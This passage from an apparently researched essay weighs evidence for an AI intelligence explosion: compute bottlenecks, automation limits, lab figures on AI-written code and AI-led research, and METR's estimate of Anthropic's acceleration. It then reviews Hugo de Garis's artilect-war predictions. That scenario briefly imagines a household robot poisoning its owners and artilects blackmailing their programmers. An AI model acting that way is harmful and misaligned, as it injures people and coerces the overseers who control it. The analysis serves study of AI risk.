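where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and ε is the weight on computing. If K is fixed, doubling L multiplies R by only 2^(1−ε). Ho and Whitfill estimated ε from what companies spend. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which makes the share of computing 59%. A broader calculation gave about 75%, and they settled on two-thirds.

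If ε is two-thirds, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and those for the other two fields are lower still. An explosion would require an original r above 3, which is close to the top of the interval for language models. This is one of the best arguments against an explosion, and it comes from the same article that supplies the main numbers in favour of one.

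Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of research effort, which combines staff and computing power at OpenAI. From late 2022, staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. With computing weighted at two-thirds, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency. That puts r at about 0.96, before adjusting for a fixed stock of computers.

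These calculations assume that the weight on computing would stay the same after automation. That is doubtful, since today's budgets reflect a world in which good researchers are scarce. With almost unlimited labour, a laboratory could plan each experiment far more carefully, learn more from small ones, and favour ideas that need little testing. How much this would help depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Economists often describe this with a more flexible formula, shown here with equal weights on the two inputs:

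R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is above zero, labour and computing are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of computers. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. In that case, if K and L both start at 1, even infinite labour can raise R only to 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
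| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2, which caps progress at about 30 times the normal speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. This cap rules out the infinite growth of the simple model, but a year of progress would still take only 12 days, which easily counts as an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition. A cap of 2 would not meet that definition, so whether limited computing power prevents an explosion depends on how tight the bottleneck is.

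Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They looked at how AI companies' use of labour and computing responded to changes in relative prices. If computing becomes cheaper and companies buy much more of it in place of labour, the two are probably substitutes. According to Ho and Whitfill's summary, the same data imply that labour and computing are substitutes if experiments can be of any size, but very strong complements if experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs.

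The assumption about size matters because better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck if experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month, each a tenth the size of its largest training run. A new method then doubles the efficiency of all training. Each experiment can now produce a better model, but so can the largest run. The laboratory can still run only ten experiments a month at a tenth of the largest run's size, however many researchers it has. Chan and colleagues accepted that a software intelligence explosion would be impossible if AI research worked this way.

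Some evidence suggests that it does work this way. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of models with and without later innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest scales. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

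However, researchers already use very small experiments to predict the performance of much larger models, and automated researchers might get better at it. The historical record may also be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that researchers may have found so many large-scale improvements because they expected to have more computers every year, and so had little reason to search for methods that make the best use of a fixed stock. Academic groups with small budgets do some of this work, and automated researchers with no new computers would have a strong reason to do more.

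This reply is plausible, but nobody has shown that enough such methods exist. Ho and Whitfill proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggested a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does either study, the shortage of computing power for experiments is probably the most serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone.

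### Tasks that resist automation

AI might do most of a researcher's job very well but still delay the rest of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) expected superintelligence by 2030 but agreed that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive.

Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how progress can stall. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, overall efficiency would only double. AI could make rapid progress for a while and then stall because it can't improve the other process. They call such episodes "growth spurts" and think them likely because AI is better at some kinds of research than others.

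Whether a stall is permanent depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining work. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, modelled this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. "Capability" in the model is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and greater efficiency helps only with those tasks. If AI does a share α of the tasks and its labour is unlimited, research can speed up by at most

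1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

compared with people doing everything themselves. Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. At σ = 0, every task is needed in a fixed proportion. Tadepalli's main estimate was 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 366 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

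The second column shows the bottleneck that Thorstad described. But the limit rises as AI takes over more tasks, very steeply when σ is 0.61. Growth can therefore keep accelerating even if AI never does every task, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough and efficiency rises fast enough to supply the AI labour.

To test the two conditions, Tadepalli calculated r for each kind of progress by comparing it with the growth of research effort. Efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold a year and the number of research staff about 2.4-fold, so r for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The estimate for capability uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Judging by the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work. Excluding the progress that came from bigger computers, r for capability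 is 3.45.

Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warned that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development. A more reliable result is that the efficiency condition was weaker than the capability condition in 80% of the draws. If that is right, the cost of running AI on tasks it can do is a bigger obstacle than the tasks it can't do.

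That conclusion depends on measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people. Choosing which experiment to run may take an expert a few minutes but be harder to automate than a week of programming. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so even a draw in which both conditions hold could fail for lack of it. On the other hand, if AI chose research directions much better than any person, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain, which may understate its effect.

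Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues reached a related result in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), which covers hardware as well as software. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that fast enough automation in both fields could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

Their approach also shows how two weak loops can support each other. Suppose that doubling the quality of software makes software research 2^0.7 times as fast and hardware research 2^0.4 times as fast, and that doubling the quality of hardware makes hardware research 2^0.7 times as fast and software research 2^0.4 times as fast. On its own, each field's progress would slow down, because its research speed would less than double each time its quality doubled. But if both double, research in each becomes 2^1.1 times as fast, which is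 more than double, so growth accelerates. In general, researchers put these exponents in a matrix and check whether its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

Such an explosion would be harder to stop with a shortage of computers, because the loop includes producing more of them. It would also be slower, because factories and data centres take time to build. Politics can also block construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

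### Training time and data

The loop's generation time also limits acceleration, and extra researchers can't easily shorten it. Eth and Davidson suggested that better algorithms might do so by making training runs shorter. Laboratories can also improve an existing model several times without training a new one from scratch.

Shorter training runs limit how much each new model improves, because a laboratory can't use the full gain from a more efficient method for both speed and quality. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the laboratory can train a model as good as its last one in nine days instead of ninety, or train for the full ninety days and get a much better model. Between those two lengths, the shorter the run, the smaller the improvement. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would slow an explosion, and said it was unclear how far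 the workarounds could go.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this by training each model on its own successful attempts at problems. AI research suits this method fairly well, because a program can often measure whether a change made training faster.

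Researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, as the AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued, the loop can continue only if data keeps improving. Removing bad text from a training set helps only once. But AI systems could design new practice problems and check the answers, so they could keep improving the data used to train their successors.

Fields without quick tests, such as biology, are a bigger problem, so AI research could accelerate while many other fields progressed much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues thought this narrow acceleration was more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities.

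### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the whole loop, rather than each obstacle separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. From past models, they estimated that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% for each point.

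Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They concluded that AI progress was probably not yet accelerating under its own power, though the loop seemed to be getting stronger.

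The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Published estimates of algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort only tripled, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because it rests on the staff's own impressions. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

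The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepted that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman at some narrow tasks, but calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argued that real research is harder than the benchmarks, that impressive statistics about AI's output hide sharply diminishing returns, and that there is no sign of runaway acceleration.

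Naam also argued that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Figures on past growth strongly support this argument. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and leading laboratories have recently been doubling or tripling their staff each year. This growth produced fast but fairly steady progress. A software intelligence explosion has to happen without more computers, so even as AI took over more of the research, its labour would have to make up for the missing growth before it could speed up progress.

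Naam credits his chart to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures suggest that the loop is a little more than half as strong as it needs to be. The weight given to computing power could explain most of the difference between their estimate and Naam's. If labour is only a third of research inputs, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. The loop is then about 5 times too weak, or about 11 times too weak if AI makes staff only twice as productive. Naam's range is therefore reasonable if experiments remain a bottleneck, but too pessimistic if AI labour can largely replace them.

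His point about the lack of acceleration is less convincing. In models such as Moravec's, progress looks almost steady until shortly before machines take over most of the work. Progress on some measures has also sped up. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about seven months in earlier years and about three months since 2024. The loop may not be responsible, because companies were also using more computing power and new training methods. And if Naam is right that such tests differ too much from real research, the faster doubling is weaker evidence than it seems.

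An average over 16 points can also hide a rapid change near the end. Cunningham and colleagues noted that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each new point is worth more than the last, the loop could cross the threshold while its average strength is still well below that level. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

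He also expected AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, even without an explosion. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that the disagreement mattered much in practice, because he expected AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects either way. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he wrote that he was increasingly sceptical of centring the AI safety debate on an intelligence explosion.

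AI companies hold the most useful numbers for judging how strong the loop is. Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on the share spent on AI labour.

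## How far do AI systems already do AI research?

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much of their own research AI does. The figures bear on three claims that people often conflate: that AI writes most of the code, that it speeds up research, and that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Each claim can be true without the next. A laboratory where AI wrote all the code would progress no faster if its researchers spent their days waiting for experiments to finish. And if AI doubled the pace of research only once, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating.

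### The share of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article that Clark co-wrote, reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code accepted into its working software in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code. People did not write all of the remaining lines, because other software generates some code automatically. By September the share written by Claude was over 90%, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

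Anthropic also counted the lines of code each engineer merged per day. The number was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. For the third quarter, the securities filing reported more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the two figures measure the same thing, the number of lines per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's research sped up nearly that much. Lines of code were always a rough measure of progress, and they are a worse one now that AI can produce them so easily.

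### Running experiments and choosing them

Researchers also must decide which experiments to run and work out what the results mean. Anthropic's evidence that AI systems can run experiments is much stronger than its evidence that they can choose which ones to run.

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so this result is no reason to expect a 52-fold gain in real training. In METR's NanoGPT test, agents made easy early gains and then got stuck, which is another reason not to extrapolate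 from tasks like this.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

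Anthropic tested judgement more directly with 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

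This sample favours the models because it contains only moments when the human choice had room for improvement. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose one decision in ten is a detour and the rest are good. The judge would then prefer the suggestions of a model with success rates of 64% and 20% on about 24% of all decisions. Such a model could still be useful for second opinions if the researcher could tell which suggestions to follow.

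Anthropic accepts that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, but doubts that this will slow progress much. It argues that major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. This is a fair description of recent AI research, but it doesn't show how long incremental work would keep producing progress without another major idea.

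### Who leads the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing measures of how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. For the first measure, Anthropic rated its own work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely by itself. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as work "led" by AI, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

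By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated with people on over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The fullest account of the method is *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

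Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and using a second copy as the evaluator doesn't remove the problem, since two copies may share the same blind spots. The choice of tasks also matters. *When AI builds itself* reports that staff use Claude for work that would otherwise not get done, such as clearing up old faults. If the sample includes many such tasks, the AI-led share can rise without AI taking over work that people used to do. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

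OpenAI measured how much its staff use AI agents. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

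By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. These figures measure effort, so an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as one in which it solves the problem.

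OpenAI also reports that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, although they had much more computing power too. Agents succeeded more often than they had in January, as judged by another AI system. However, over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the work hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

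### From more code to faster research

The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people, who compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they thought they would produce without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In early 2025, METR timed experienced open-source programmers on their own projects and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a follow-up with later tools (METR, 2026), programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups include no effect. METR thought AI had probably sped the programmers up, and that the gain could be much larger among the people and tasks missing from the experiment. These trials used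 AI from 2025, so they are poor evidence about the agents that Anthropic and OpenAI use now.

In July, METR (2026) tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's output. The simplest version of its calculation is:

gain in output = M^β

Here M is the increase in code and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = ½, output rises 2.83-fold. More flexible formulas gave increases between 2.33-fold and 2.91-fold. All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. With the later figure of M = 45, the simple formula gives a 6.7-fold increase, which suggests the assumption no longer holds.

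Making researchers more productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because they still need computing power for their experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that AI progress would double if researchers did everything about five times as fast. It thought the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implied they would need to be about eight times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, which Redwood took to mean a gain of about 40 times.

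The figure of eight comes from giving labour a weight of one-third, as Ho and Whitfill did, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Anthropic's estimate corresponds to a weight of about 0.19, which makes extra research labour much less useful. If a laboratory's staff became five times as productive, its pace would double on Redwood's view but rise by only about a third on Anthropic's.

### Has progress as a whole sped up?

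The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test results, training, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion is narrower than AP's (2026) report that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. It covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far it applied to messier real-world work.

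METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The next table compares that measurement's results with an earlier acceleration that Epoch AI found in the original index.

| What is compared | Growth rate, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Best score from any company, after April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, after October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
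| Anthropic's models, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, in METR's analysis | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

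The estimated speedup also depends heavily on the chosen starting date. Earlier in the year, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discussed Anthropic's own calculations after the release of Mythos Preview. The score was rising 1.86 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The larger figure depends almost entirely on a single jump over two months, and METR's later estimate is much closer to the smaller one.

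Epoch's original index shows a similar pattern. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch data insight from September 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the following week. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154. If the scores are comparable, that is a gain of 20 points in a year, or about 1.4 times the trend. But given the uncertainty in Gemini's score alone, the gain could be anywhere from 16 to 22 points, so a single year's results can't establish how much progress has accelerated.

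High scores on the index also don't guarantee useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard expected of an employee.

METR's main time-horizon figure requires a model to succeed half the time. By that measure, *When AI builds itself* gives time horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the overall trend has recently been a doubling about every four months, but these three models don't show growth speeding up after 2025. The time horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second.

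METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours, because its existing tasks couldn't measure much beyond that. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, since a model that already gets nearly everything right can't score much higher. If progress were accelerating now, these measures could miss some of it.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

An acceleration alone does not show feedback, because progress can speed up for other reasons. The 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index came when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Epoch noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. People found better ways to train AI, probably with very little help from AI itself.

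METR's finding is stronger evidence because METR tried to separate the causes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. An intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, in which years of progress take months, would require a much larger speed-up.

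Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help its competitors. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during this period, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment, and its conclusion was less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own public statement.

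In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) pointed out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

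So the first claim is true at Anthropic, and the second probably is too, but the evidence for the third is much weaker. AI now helps improve AI, which is recursive self-improvement in the wide sense. But a doubled pace could be a single step up, as in the weak form of the explosion premise, or the start of a continuing acceleration. METR compared an earlier rate with a later one, which can't distinguish between the two. A software intelligence explosion would also require progress to continue at this pace without a growing supply of computers, and it might not, even if faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

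METR did find reasons to expect more acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If a repeat of the assessment in 2027 showed that the pace had risen again, mainly because of better AI, that would be far better evidence of a self-feeding loop than any count of AI-written code.

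## What did Hugo de Garis predict, and how did he argue for it?

Evidence about AI research can show how fast machines are improving, but Hugo de Garis's predicted artilect war also depends on how people respond to them.

### How the prediction grew

Hugo de Garis predicted in the *AI Magazine* article *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989) that computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within a human generation, and that researchers would know how to use these neurons in brainlike ways within two generations. He expected the main political question of the twenty-first century to be which species should dominate the planet, and he called for a world conference to discuss it.

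In May 1989 he also wrote a paper for philosophers, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). He argued that few physicists of the 1930s had thought hard about what splitting the uranium atom might lead to, and he feared that AI researchers were making the same mistake. He noted that people can at least stay in control of an atomic bomb, because it is "totally stupid". He already divided humanity into Cosmists and "Terras", as he then called the Terrans, and expected a bitter conflict between them on a "planetary and military scale". But he gave no death toll, and he suggested that the Cosmists could avoid this conflict by moving to a distant planet and building their artilects there. He expected some Terran politicians to reject even this, because the artilects could return and overcome Earth's defences.

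Within about ten years, de Garis was describing the conflict as a war that would kill billions. *Artilects & stuff*, a mailing-list post apparently from September 1999, quotes him as calling such a war "almost inevitable" before the end of the twenty-first century. In the 2001 draft of his book, he called it almost certain. In the summary of the 2008 conference paper, he wrote that the war "will" kill billions, but later in the paper he wrote that the dispute "may" lead to one.

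### From household robots to a first strike

The 2008 paper sets out the steps most clearly. First, molecule-sized robots let neuroscientists see how the brain works, and engineers copy what the neuroscientists find. Artificial brains then become good enough to control useful household robots, and the industry that makes them grows into the largest in the world. The robots get smarter every year, and their owners begin to ask how smart they will become and whether anyone should set a limit.

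In de Garis's scenario, the debate spreads from specialists to the public as the gap between robots and people narrows, and political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions. As alarm turns into panic, people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn and sabotage robot factories. The Terrans decide that they must act while humans can still win. De Garis thought that a world government would probably exist by the middle of the century, and he imagined the Terrans seizing it in a coup and starting to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Terrans plan to kill millions, but the Cosmists have been following their arguments and have armed themselves, so they strike back quickly and billions die.

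De Garis had told a different story in 2001, in which the turning point is a disaster caused by machines. A household robot might poison its owners, for example, or a network of artilects might blackmail its programmers. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries resist at first, perhaps including Japan, which might depend heavily on the industry, but eventually almost all of them accept the ban. If people can build artilects in their basements, democracies will have to spy on their citizens to enforce the ban.

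The Cosmists then form a secret society. A few hundred of them move to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order. They start to build artilects and develop a weapon, perhaps a plague of tiny machines, to deter an attack. When the Terrans find out, the two sides threaten to destroy each other, and war may follow. If the Terrans win, later generations of Cosmists try again until they succeed.

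De Garis offered this only as a sample scenario. He said the details mattered little because most scenarios would lead to a major war. That makes the forecast hard to test, since he could concede that any particular step was wrong and still keep his conclusion.

Where the Cosmists live matters a great deal for the death toll, however. If they live on an asteroid, they can use a weapon that kills billions on Earth without killing themselves. In the 2008 version, the two sides live among each other, so a weapon that killed billions indiscriminately would kill many of its users' own supporters. De Garis didn't explain why either side would choose such a weapon.

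### The arithmetic of a godlike machine

De Garis called artilects "godlike" because of how many bits, or 0s and 1s, he thought they could process. He estimated the brain's rate as follows:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits a second = 10¹⁶ bits a second

For the machine, he assumed that engineers would learn to store one bit on every atom. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each could switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object could process about 10³⁹ bits a second, which is the figure de Garis gave in 2001. In 2008 he used 10⁴⁰, and 10⁵² for an artilect the size of an asteroid:

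hand-held artilect: 10⁴⁰ / 10¹⁶ = 10²⁴ times the brain's rate

asteroid-sized artilect: 10⁵² / 10¹⁶ = 10³⁶ times the brain's rate

The 2001 draft gives at least 10⁵⁵ for the asteroid, but the numbers are so large that a factor of a thousand doesn't affect the argument. The roughness of de Garis's estimate for the brain doesn't affect it either, because even if the brain processed a million times as much as he thought, the hand-held machine would still be 10¹⁸ times faster.

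The assumptions about engineering matter much more, especially the one about heat. An ordinary computer loses information. One of its basic parts, the AND gate, takes in two bits and puts out one, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output. In the 1960s, Rolf Landauer discovered that erasing information produces heat. At room temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. An apple-sized machine that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a million times as much power as humanity uses.

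De Garis knew that such a machine would explode, and his solution was reversible computing. Every gate has as many outputs as inputs, so no information is lost. The computer works out an answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards to its starting point. This takes about twice as long but, in principle, produces almost no heat.

Nobody has built a powerful computer of this kind, and without one the factor of 10²⁴ is out of reach. But even an ordinary 100-watt machine, if it produced no more heat than Landauer's minimum, could process about 3.5 × 10²² bits a second, which is 3.5 million times de Garis's figure for the brain. So the physics allows machines to be much faster than brains even if his most extravagant numbers are wrong.

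He also expected too much of quantum computers. A register of N quantum bits can be in a combination of 2ᴺ states, and he concluded that the computer could test all of them at once. But measuring the register gives only one result, so a quantum computer is faster only on problems where it can make the right answer a likely result.

### Who will design the mind?

A high processing rate does not make a machine intelligent, because a fast machine with the wrong program just produces useless results faster. De Garis himself said that the best supercomputers in 2008 were already close to 10¹⁶ bits a second but were "far from being intelligent by human standards".

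De Garis answered that neuroscience would supply the design. Once scientists could examine the brain's circuits in detail, they could compare Einstein's brain with an ordinary one and find the features that go with high intelligence, such as more connections per neuron in certain regions. Engineers could then extend these features beyond the human range. De Garis hoped that this work would develop into an "intelligence theory", in which human intelligence is one point among many possible ones.

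This is a research programme rather than a result. A pattern that explains differences in intelligence between people might not hold far beyond the most intelligent person. Intelligence also has no agreed scale, so "10²⁴ times the human level" can describe a machine's speed but not its intelligence.

De Garis's own work shows how much remained to be done. The brain-building machine he described in 2001 bred small neural networks of about 1,000 neurons each. People then had to connect up to 64,000 of these networks by hand. Some networks did not evolve as his team wanted, or did not evolve at all, and the team had no theory of how to improve them. In 1993 he had said he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In 2001 the machine could handle 75 million, and he still had not built an artificial brain.

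### How have his dated forecasts done?

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory stores one bit on each atom | 2001, 2008 | About 2020 | Missed |
| Robots with artificial brains clean homes, mind children and hold conversations | 2001 | About 2021 | Missed, though conversational software spread soon afterwards |
| Molecular robots build things atom by atom | 2001 | 2020 to 2030 | Not yet |
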